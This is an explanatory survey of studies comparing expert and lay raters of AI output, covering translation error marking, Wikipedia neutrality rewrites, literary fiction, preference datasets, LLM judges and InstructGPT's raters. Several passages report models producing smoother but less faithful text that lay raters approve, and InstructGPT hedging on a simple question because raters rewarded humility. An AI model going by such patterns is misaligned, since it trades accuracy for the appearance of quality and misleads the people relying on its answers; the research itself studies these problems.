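The largest difference is between WMT's annotators and the in-house evaluators, who used nearly the same method. Careful selection and more time can therefore help raters without professional experience mark many more errors. The in-house evaluators marked almost as many major errors as the professionals, though not necessarily the same ones. Overall, the in-house evaluators' marks covered 52% of the professionals' marks, and the WMT annotators' marks covered 21%. Some of the professionals' lead may come from their method, which was more detailed and had five levels of severity.

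A second study by many of the same researchers, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), removed that problem by giving professionals and lay assessors the same method and training materials. All but one of the researchers were at the Russian technology company Yandex. The texts were 600 English–Russian translations by people and machines, including Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and GPT-4.1. The researchers chose passages on which translations differed, so the errors were probably harder to find than in a random sample.

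Three professionals marked each translation. The researchers used two of the professionals' sets of marks as references and compared everyone else's marks, including the third professional's, with each set.

| Raters | Reference errors found | Severe errors found | Own marks confirmed | Better translation identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Lay assessors, seeing two translations together | 39.3% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 68.0% |
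| Lay assessors, seeing one at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| WMT's annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% | 61.9% | 42.7% |

The professionals also saw two translations together, so the second row is the fairest comparison. They found about 10 percentage points more of the severe errors than the lay assessors did. Both groups' marks matched the reference about equally often, which suggests that the lay assessors' weakness was missing errors rather than marking false ones. WMT's annotators are an extreme case because they made very few marks, though most were right. They often had no marks on which to base a choice between two translations, which is probably why they identified the better one less than half the time.

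The professionals' hit rate of 46.8% measures how often one professional finds what another marked, and either may be wrong, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that they detect errors poorly. The comparison also reflects time as well as skill, because the professionals spent a median of 14 minutes per segment and the lay assessors 5. With those reservations, professionals still notice more errors in translations by 2024 and 2025 models. Their advantage is moderate over selected and trained lay raters and very large over WMT's annotators, who spent about a minute per segment. This matters because error marking is now common practice at WMT. Its 2026 evaluation collected 561,481 error marks on 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

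Lay readers can also notice differences without seeing the original. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, recruited 15 keen readers to compare published English translations of 15 novels with versions produced by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 working together. Comparing short passages side by side, the readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases. After reading long excerpts, they preferred it in 19 of 30, which was not a significant difference. They could not reliably tell which version was the machine's, guessing correctly 17 times out of 30. Their preference concerned clarity, ease and immersion, which an English reader can judge, but it does not show whether they would have noticed a change of meaning.

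The distinction between fluency and accuracy matters more with newer models, because revision improves the two unequally. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had nine language models, including GPT-5.2, revise their own literary translations. Human evaluators preferred the revised version for fluency 98% of the time, but were much more divided on accuracy. When DeepSeek-V3 revised its translations without seeing the source text, their fluency rose by 2.0 points on an automatic 100-point measure and their accuracy fell by 3.8. A rater who read only the translation would probably approve of that change.

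The strongest models of late 2026 still lose details in translation that only someone who knows the original would notice. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 71 famous lines from Soviet comedies. Both models translated ordinary dialogue naturally but often flattened the famous lines unless they were given a human-checked explanation of why each line was difficult. With that help, GPT-6 Sol came close to the approved translations on most of the films. The study did not compare professional and lay raters, but one of its examples shows the difficulty a lay rater would face. A kindergarten director playing a wolf introduces himself in a comic rhyming couplet, and Opus 5.5, without help, ended its version with "I know a thing or two about piglets". The sentence is accurate and idiomatic, and someone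 reading only the English could not tell that the original rhymed.

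## Wikipedia neutrality and literary prose: lay preferences against trained judgment

Raters usually need a second language to find a mistranslation, but they can check a Wikipedia article for neutrality or judge literary fiction in their own language. Lay and trained readers still judge these texts differently, and with fiction it isn't obvious that either group is wrong.

### The policy and the editors' corrections

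Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy requires articles to represent all significant published views fairly and in proportion. Editors must not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as opinions, and should prefer nonjudgmental language.

Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky studied edits that Wikipedia editors made to keep articles neutral in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013). They found two main kinds of biased wording. Framing bias is praise, blame or one-sided vocabulary, such as calling large houses "McMansions". Epistemological bias makes a claim seem more or less certain than it should. Changing "claimed" to "stated", for instance, removes a hint of doubt.

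Recasens and colleagues give examples in which editors treated "pointed out" in opposite ways. One editor changed it to "said" in a sentence about a conspiracy theory, while another inserted "points out" into a sentence in which a writer calls slavery cruel. The researchers explain that a verb that presupposes a claim is unbiased if the community accepts the claim and biased if only one side does. Using Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid, they found the edited word in only 10% of their test sentences.

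Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, built a much larger collection, the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. They gathered 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 whose editors had given neutrality as a reason, and extracted about 180,000 before-and-after sentence pairs. When they checked 500 pairs by hand, 5.6% did not concern bias. Editors with less than a month's experience made 15% of the neutrality corrections but 34% of all edits. This may be because the policy takes time to learn, though newcomers may also avoid disputed articles.

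Each pair in the corpus records one editor's decision, and another editor might have disagreed. To isolate changes related to bias, Pryzant and colleagues discarded revisions that changed more than one sentence or more than half the words, and those that corrected spelling or grammar. As a result, the corpus makes Wikipedia's editors look more restrained than they are.

### Can lay readers find the biased word?

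Recasens and colleagues gave crowdworkers 230 sentences in which an editor had changed a single word for neutrality. The workers read Wikipedia's definition of a biased statement and two examples, then typed the word they thought made each sentence biased. Ten workers judged each sentence.

Individual workers named the editor's word 30% of the time. Random guessing would have succeeded about 2% of the time, so the workers could clearly detect something. Taking the most popular answer among the ten raised accuracy to only 37%. Any two workers chose the same word 41% of the time, so they agreed with each other more often than with the editor.

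Some of the apparent errors may be defensible. In a sentence about Christians who "eschew orthodox theology", the workers picked "eschew" as the biased word, but the editor had changed "orthodox", which takes a side in a religious dispute. A reader unfamiliar with that dispute would probably find "eschew" more loaded. Recasens and colleagues report that people had the most trouble with words like "orthodox", which are one-sided only within a particular topic.

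Pryzant and colleagues later ran the same kind of test with 3,000 crowdworkers, who found the word the editor had corrected 54% of the time. The researchers contrast this with the 37% for untrained workers. For other ratings in their study, workers had to pass a five-question test on spotting bias, and about half of the 30,000 who took it failed. Some instruction and screening may explain the better result, but the sentences also differed. A small language model trained on the editors' corrections found the word 76% of the time.

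Both tests were easier than real rating in one respect, because the workers knew that every sentence contained a biased word. The tests measure how well people can locate a violation they have been told about, but a rater comparing two chatbot answers would first have to suspect that there was one.

### Crowdworkers choose the model's rewrite

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the corpus to compare editors' corrections with GPT-4's. The study's models are now outdated. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that the researchers first released the work in 2024 and that GPT-4 dates from 2023.

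The researchers first asked GPT-4 and two other models to label texts as biased or neutral. Together, the models flagged 63% of the biased texts and 47% of the neutral ones as biased, and giving them Wikipedia's policy made no significant difference. The models often reacted to a loaded word without considering who had used it. GPT-4, for example, objected to a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

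GPT-4 then rewrote 200 biased texts under four different prompts. On average, it removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but only 37% of its own removals matched theirs. It added or removed about 14 words per text, compared with about 4 for the editors. The editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it removed.

Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited 147 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, to see which rewrites people preferred. The participants read an introduction to neutral language on Wikipedia and practised on three edits, with feedback. In each of ten trials, they then saw the biased original and two unlabelled rewrites in random order, one by an editor and one by GPT-4. They chose which rewrite increased neutrality more and which read more fluently.

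The raters saw only rewrites from the two prompts that told GPT-4 to change no more than necessary. One asked for a neutral version, and the other had the model criticise the text against Wikipedia's neutrality policy before revising it.

| | Simple prompt | Self-criticism prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Editors' removals that GPT-4 also made | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4's removals that editors also made | 47% | 36% |
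| Participants who found GPT-4's version more neutral | 70% | 69% |
| Participants who found GPT-4's version more fluent | 65% | 57% |

In a pilot that let participants call the two versions equal, they did so 21% of the time, but GPT-4 kept a similar lead. The result also held among participants who had answered all three practice questions correctly, so misunderstanding of the task probably doesn't explain it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% share gives GPT-4's version a lead of about 0.85 points. A model trained on these choices would learn to rewrite more than Wikipedia's editors do.

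This is not a miss rate, because Ashkinaze's participants were choosing between two attempts to correct the violation, and often both had removed the offending word. Pryzant and colleagues asked screened crowdworkers to compare editors' corrections with the biased originals, and the workers rated the corrections as less biased on average. Crowdworkers can therefore tell a correction from a violation at least some of the time.

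### One correction in detail

One of the texts was about a language of Java. It began with "Unfortunately", which expresses the writer's regret, and ended with a phrase that was missing some words.

| Version | "Unfortunately" | How often people use the language | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Present | "rarely used" | "especially because they think out of date" |
| Wikipedia editor | Removed | "rarely used" | Unchanged |
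| GPT-4, simple prompt | Removed | "rarely used" | "possibly because it is perceived as out of date" |
| GPT-4, self-criticism | Removed | "less commonly used" | "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences" |

All three rewrites remove the word that the editor considered a violation. Not counting small words such as "they", the simple prompt's version removes three words ("unfortunately", "especially" and "think"), one of which the editor also removed. It therefore makes 100% of the editor's removals, but only a third of its own removals match the editor's.

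Among its other changes, "It is perceived as" repairs the grammar, which has nothing to do with neutrality. "Possibly" makes the explanation less certain, which is relevant to the neutrality policy, but whether it is an improvement depends on the source. The word is appropriate if the writer was guessing, but not if a survey found that young Javanese consider the language old-fashioned.

The self-criticism version goes further by weakening "rarely" to "less commonly" and replacing a specific reason with a vague one. An editor might object that the sentence no longer matches its source. A reader who sees only the sentence can't detect the mismatch and would probably find the new version smooth and impartial.

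### Polish, or a fuller use of the policy?

Participants may have rewarded good prose. The corpus made this more likely because Pryzant and colleagues had left out revisions that corrected grammar. The editors' versions therefore tended to keep the originals' mistakes, while GPT-4 could fix them. Ashkinaze and colleagues standardised capitalisation and punctuation spacing before the experiment, but phrases like "they think out of date" remained.

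Fluency does not fully explain why participants judged GPT-4's versions more neutral, though. GPT-4's lead in fluency was much smaller with the self-criticism prompt (57% against 65%), but its lead in neutrality was almost the same. If participants had simply called the more fluent version more neutral, both leads should have shrunk. They may still have been responding to some other surface quality, such as a formal tone.

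GPT-4 may also have applied the policy more fully than the editors did. In one text, a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in the other, and neither phrase means that the treatments work. Pryzant and colleagues also examined 50 errors by their own, much older models, and judged that 80% of the changes that differed from the editor's still made the sentence neutral.

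Other examples favour the editors. An editor deleted "noted" before a photographer's name, while the self-criticism version praised the photographer as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". Ashkinaze and colleagues credit GPT-4 with replacing "gimmick" in a text about a wrestler, but that is the ordinary word in professional wrestling for a performer's character, so an editor who follows wrestling would have had good reason to keep it. Even "claims to treat" is debatable. The editors studied by Recasens and colleagues sometimes removed "claimed" because it casts doubt.

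Readers and editors may also mean different things by neutrality. User tests recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work, found that experienced readers associate it with a lack of emotion, while experienced editors were more concerned with how closely a claim matches its source. Readers in the tests were also unsure why a tool had flagged certain wording as promotional. All three rewrites of the Java sentence are neutral by the readers' definition, and GPT-4's are perhaps the calmest. Participants in the experiment could not have applied the editors' definition, because they saw neither the sources nor the rest of the article.

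The study cannot settle the matter because no Wikipedia editors rated the pairs. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that a panel of editors would have been ideal but is hard to recruit. Others have had the same difficulty. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reviewed research on automatically generating Wikipedia content and found only four studies that used experienced editors as raters. In one, by Piccardi and others, editors' ratings of suggestions for new article sections differed significantly from those of crowdworkers who had no experience of Wikipedia. The editors considered whether a suggestion made linguistic sense, but also whether an article on that subject should have such a section.

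A better experiment would give editors and crowdworkers the same pairs, with the sources attached and the grammar corrected in every version. If the crowdworkers then stopped preferring the model's version, their original preference was probably due to polish. If the editors preferred the model's version too, the original corrections were probably incomplete.

### Newer models

Later work has not run that experiment, but some of it bears on why GPT-4 changed so much. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to test prompts for neutralising text from an extended version of the corpus. Adding a detailed definition of the policy and five examples of corrections brought the model's versions much closer to the editors'. For English sentences, the score on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.34 to 0.55.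 A classifier trained to recognise neutral style rated 91% of the results as neutral, compared with about 90% under a minimal prompt. The examples apparently showed the model how lightly editors correct a sentence, but made little difference to whether the result sounded neutral. Both measures are automatic, and a sentence can score well while still containing a word the editor would have objected to.

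*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had language models rate the neutrality of articles from Wikipedia and its AI-written rival on a five-point scale, using a definition based on NPOV. When the researchers reworded the prompt, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This is good evidence that the ratings are consistent, but not that they are accurate.

Editors were less impressed with AI writing than Ashkinaze's participants were. In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), they complained that language models often break the neutrality policy by sounding too positive or promotional. New editors found AI text particularly hard to handle because they had not yet learned to make complex judgments about it. Interviews do not measure how often such violations occur, and editors may remember the worst cases. Still, the complaint is about pleasant wording, which a lay reader might let through.

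Training on editors' decisions seems to work better than describing the policy in a prompt. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), models trained on past corrections have generally judged the tone of Wikipedia articles well. They may not work as well on other sources, where a difference in style can look like a difference in neutrality. For *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google instead trained their own annotators, who criticised each other's work over several rounds and produced 300 examples of answers to sensitive questions. The answers had to be informative, diverse and impartial. This standard resembles Wikipedia's policy, but meeting it does not make someone an experienced Wikipedia editor.

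### Trained and general readers of fiction

Unlike the Wikipedia study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) directly compares trained and general readers on the same pairs of fiction passages. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, all but one of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages from each author and a description of what to write.

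The 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated readers recruited through Prolific, then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In some comparisons, raters chose the better-written passage. In others, they also saw the author's original passage and chose which of the two better captured its style.

In a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to reproduce the passage from the description. They left the original passages that the writers and models were trying to emulate out of the training data.

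The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than the choices behind them. Trained readers' odds ratio for the quality of the first AI passages was 0.13, but this does not mean that they chose the AI 13% of the time. The ratio divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins. If the AI wins a share p of the comparisons, these are p / (1 − p) and (1 − p) / p, so

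odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore corresponds to a p of about 27%. The table converts the other odds ratios the same way and adds the agreement within each group, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

| AI passages and question | Trained readers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Kappa, trained | Kappa, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
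| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

For the prompted passages, which way training would push the model depends on who the raters are. Trained readers preferred the human writing almost three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the AI writing on quality and were evenly split on style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI writing, general readers by a wider margin.

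The general readers barely agreed with one another. Carelessness could partly explain this, since they earned about $15 an hour while the trained readers earned $75 or $100 for ten comparisons. But everyone had to explain their choices, and the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. Random clicking also cannot account for a 70% preference. More likely, the general readers leaned the same way overall, but their individual tastes varied a great deal.

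*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the same 28 writers with 131 lay judges. It counts the majority verdict on each pair, from three experts or five lay judges. Expert majorities preferred the human writing in 82.7% of the prompted pairs but the AI writing in 62% of the fine-tuned pairs. Lay majorities preferred the AI writing on quality in 56% of the prompted pairs and 69% of the fine-tuned pairs. The experts' 82.7% is higher than their individual rate of about 73% because majority voting tends to enlarge a lead. The experts' agreement figures match those of the larger study exactly, so the two papers almost certainly use the same expert judgments and do not confirm each other independently.

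### Were the experts detecting poor writing or a machine?

The experts may have changed their minds because fine-tuning improved the writing, or because it removed the signs they had used to recognize machine-written text. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained readers were much less likely to choose passages with a high Pangram score. On style, going from the lowest score to the highest cut the odds of being chosen by a factor of 6.3. But Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so its score is nearly equivalent to a label for human or AI authorship. The factor of 6.3 is also nearly identical to the preference for human passages already reported (1 / 0.16 = 6.25). The result therefore mostly repeats the finding that trained readers preferred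 human writing, and it doesn't explain why they did.

Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices before fine-tuning, and for almost none afterwards. Adding two other measures of style raised the 16% to only about 25%. A cliché is both a fault in the writing and a typical sign of AI, so an expert who rejects clichéd writing could be reacting to either.

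The experts' written reasons suggest that they noticed faults in the prose. Two of them, judging the same pair of passages in the style of the French writer Annie Ernaux, independently criticised one for over-explaining the narrator's discomfort among richer people. Both preferred the other passage, in which the narrator watches a wealthy girl eat yogurt and remarks that she herself didn't know what yogurt was. General readers more often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Their explanations were also shorter, averaging 79 words against the experts' 126, and they cited particular lines less often.

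Judges can still form a first impression and then find detailed reasons to support it. In interviews after the study, several writers said they had thought they could recognise AI writing, and one said that "you want to always be picking the person". A writer who wanted this might have looked harder for faults in a passage they suspected was AI-written. The researchers did not tell the judges which passages were AI-written, but the judges could still guess.

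The results for the fine-tuned passages suggest that experts weren't only reacting to signs of AI. If those signs had been their sole objection, removing them should have made preferences roughly equal, but trained readers chose the AI passages for style 74% of the time, so they must have liked something in them. The evidence on quality is weaker because the figure was closer to equal, at 58%, with a plausible range of about 52% to 63%. The experts probably objected to real weaknesses in the prompted writing, and some may have judged it more harshly because they recognised it as AI. Separating the two effects would require human passages full of AI-style clichés, or AI passages whose clichés an editor had removed.

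The setup also favored the fine-tuned model, which had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 passages and a description and were imitating someone else's voice. The result is weak evidence of how the model's writing would compare with the same people's own fiction.

### Broken rules and differences of taste

Wikipedia has a written policy, so "Unfortunately" in the sentence about Java is strictly a violation, and a rater who approves it has made a mistake. People can disagree about cases such as "claims to treat", but they are disagreeing about how to apply a shared rule.

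Fiction has no comparable rule against explaining characters' feelings. Creative-writing courses may discourage it, and the trained readers agreed with one another at kappas of 0.41 to 0.67, which shows that they shared a good deal of taste. Some of that taste may reflect where they studied. All lived in the United States, most were pursuing the same degree, and one writer compared the sameness of AI prose with the sameness that MFA programmes encourage. General readers who enjoyed the clearer passage missed no violations, because there were none, so it makes no sense to calculate their hit rate.

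In Coyne's terms, each group supplies evidence about the views of a different community. A company that wants to please ordinary book buyers should ask them, while one that wants to help writers publish in literary magazines should ask people who read and edit those magazines. Even "ordinary readers" is too broad a category. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages, and 54% of the choices favoured the AI. The keen readers of translated novels in Ferstler and colleagues' study tended to prefer the human text in short passages, although they were judging much newer models.

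The question about style falls between a rule and a taste, because judges can check a passage against the author's original. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", though Wallace was famous for long sentences. The complaint is a mistake if the question is which passage sounds more like Wallace, but a good answer if it is which one the reader prefers.

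## Preference datasets and released chatbots

Researchers picked the texts in the translation, Wikipedia and fiction studies to test particular standards. But most preference data comes from whatever people ask a chatbot, and raters only have to say which of two answers is better. Many of these pairs contain no violation, so differences between experts and crowdworkers are harder to interpret.

### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

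MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. It was built to learn which pairs need a human rater and which an AI model can judge. Two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle.

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models, the experts held a graduate degree in the request's field. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, add that the creators recruited raters through Prolific and judged their expertise by their education, so the experts were also platform workers. A chemistry degree makes a rater more likely to be able to check a chemical claim, but it does not measure how often that rater catches a false one.

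*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared labels from experts and crowdworkers. The two experts rating a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, which left no majority label. Jha therefore based the main result on the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 pairs), and on the other 14.4% one group chose a winner while the other called a tie.

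When the remaining pairs are included, the result depends heavily on how split pools are counted. If a split counts as a tie, the pools name opposite winners on the same 265 or so pairs, which make up 2.5% of all pairs. If answer A wins whenever either rater in the pool picked it, the figure rises to 29.8%, but many of the outcomes then depend on the rule rather than on the raters' choices.

The 9.2% does not necessarily come from expertise. Suppose that all raters, expert or not, pick the more popular answer in each pair with probability 0.8 and never call a tie. Two raters will agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If two such teams rate the same pair and each is unanimous, the chance that they chose opposite winners is

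2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / 0.68² ≈ 11%

A reversal rate of about 9% could therefore arise even if the two pools did not differ. Comparing one team of crowdworkers with another would test this directly, but MultiPref has only two crowdworkers per pair of responses.

Jha's second dataset supports the same conclusion. It uses MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots, whose creators rated some of the same answers as the experts they recruited. Neither group consisted of crowdworkers, but on 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

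People also sometimes contradict their own judgements. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. The students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better answer in each pair. In about 12% of cases, a student's scores favoured the opposite answer to the one they chose.

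Jha's figure is good evidence that hiring a different pool changes many individual labels, but weak evidence about how many faults experts notice and crowdworkers miss. It also does not show that the experts' labels were right, since specialists can disagree for principled reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, for example, clinicians disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies.

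### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Jha also ranked MultiPref's six models by win rate, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers', and the order was identical. Switching pools changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. When the pools disagree about individual answers, a model loses some comparisons and gains others, so most of the changes cancel out.

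Two neighbouring models in the ranking swap places only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between the models. Jha estimated that this difference in shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it is normally distributed, the chance of a swap is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the gap divided by 2.6. For the two closest models, which were 0.8 points apart, that chance was 38%.

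With more models in the same range of win rates, the gaps shrink and more neighbouring pairs can swap places. Ten evenly spaced models would be about 2.2 points apart, which gives each neighbouring pair roughly a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that none of the nine pairs swaps is then about 14%.

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|
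| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |
| 50 | 0.4 points | Almost 100% |

These are rough estimates. Jha trusts them partly because randomly resampling the real data also moved at least one model 28% of the time. But the 28% in the table assumes that the six models are evenly spaced. Their actual gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, for which the same formula gives about 62%. The formula may therefore exaggerate the risk for larger rankings too. Still, public rankings often list dozens of models with very similar scores, so a stable order among six models is weak evidence that those rankings are stable.

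### What a reward model would learn

Jha suspects that the choice of rater pool affects reward models more than rankings, because a ranking averages thousands of labels while a reward model adjusts its scores in response to individual pairs. Jha calls this a conjecture and did not train any reward models.

Random disagreements between experts and crowdworkers would mostly weaken a reward model's training signal, but the model can learn disagreements that share a cause. Suppose the two groups disagree only about overconfident medical answers, which crowdworkers favour and which make up 3% of the data, and all six chatbots give such answers equally often. The chatbots would rank the same under either group's ratings, but a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn to favour those answers.

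MultiPref is poorly suited to finding such a pattern, because its raters mostly expressed general preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of its pairs, leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. They read a sample of the pairs with diverging preferences to find the causes, and often found more than one.

| Cause of disagreement in MultiPref | Share of sampled disagreements |
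|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% |
| Formatting | 20% |
| An unclear request | 20% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% |
| Safety | 16% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% |

Only about one disagreement in seven involved an error. In another disagreement, raters chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. A graduate degree gives a rater no special authority on that question. A dataset with so many questions of taste could obscure even a large difference in how well experts and crowdworkers detect violations.

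Developers also cannot tell from a reward model's scores alone where raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Skywork-Reward, a large public model, assigned its preferred answer an average 84% chance of winning when raters agreed on a winner, and 76% when most of them had called a tie.

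*ResponseRank* describes a way to keep some of this information by treating a preference as stronger when more of the four raters share it. This raised a reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3.0 percentage points. The method works well when disagreement means that two answers are nearly equal. But if both experts notice a dangerous error and both crowdworkers miss it, the method would count the two-to-two split as weak evidence.

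### LLM judges and the crowd

Developers often use language models, called LLM judges, instead of people to rate other models' outputs. They usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, so the result may depend on which people they ask.

Jha gave 2,500 MultiPref pairs to each of three openly available models, two from Alibaba's Qwen series and one from Google. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order. The agreement figures below count only the pairs on which the model gave the same verdict both times.

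| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Reversed its verdict when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three judges sided with the crowd more often, but the difference was modest and depended on the method. In the main analysis, which Jha had chosen in advance and which included the inconsistent verdicts, the crowd led by only 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of these results were compatible with no difference. The order of the answers and the output format each had a much larger effect than the choice of human pool. One judge gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 pairs when Jha changed only the output format.

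The cause is unknown. Jha suggests that companies may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not check because the training data is not public. The experts' labels may also be less consistent than the crowd's, in which case any judge would match them less often. Jha does not report how often the two crowdworkers disagreed, so this remains possible. All three judges were small enough to run on a single workstation, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

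Agreement between language-model judges does not show that their labels are correct. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used a language model to label answers to legal questions, then had three other models relabel all 2,400 answers. The new labels left 91.7% of the preferences unchanged and reversed 1.2%. This suggests that the choice of model made little difference, but a mistake shared by all four models would also leave the preferences unchanged. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time on faithfulness (whether an answer sticks to its sources), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.379 because most answers got the same label. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with one another more than human raters did, and suggest that this may reflect a lack of diversity.

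### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters have to choose an answer even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference data contains many such answers and that developers mistake them for human values.

Some raters judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These are extreme cases. Across three pairs of equivalent requests in PluriHarms, 70.8% of raters' scores differed by 15 points or less, while 16.7% differed by more than 30.

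The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, so the contradictions did not cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. The choice of raters can therefore change many labels even when nobody in the pool is an expert.

The changed labels are not necessarily better, because a rater can be consistent and still wrong. Someone who scores every request 100 never contradicts themselves. Raters who make finer distinctions have more room to vary, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters improves a reward model.

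Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency, so a developer cannot use these characteristics to screen out inconsistent raters. The results suggest an inexpensive alternative, which is to repeat a few items. This would reveal inconsistency directly, but it would miss a rater who approves the same subtle violation every time.

### The raters behind InstructGPT and Sparrow

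InstructGPT, a well-known chatbot from 2022, used about 40 contractors as general raters, who agreed with one another on 72.6% of a sample of comparisons. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons, so they usually could not see where a second rater would have disagreed.

OpenAI generally told raters to skip an item if they lacked the expertise to judge it. This probably prevented some bad labels, but it also gave the reward model fewer examples from the subjects where informed labels mattered most. When labelling training data, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they had to do the reverse. A training label could therefore favour an answer containing a false statement even if the rater had noticed the error.

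The finished model reflected the instructions in other ways. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged so much because they had told raters to reward the model for being humble about what it knew.

They also tested whether reward models learned the preferences of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out, so they mostly learned preferences common to the pool. Because all the raters came from the same pool, the test could not reveal a blind spot they shared.

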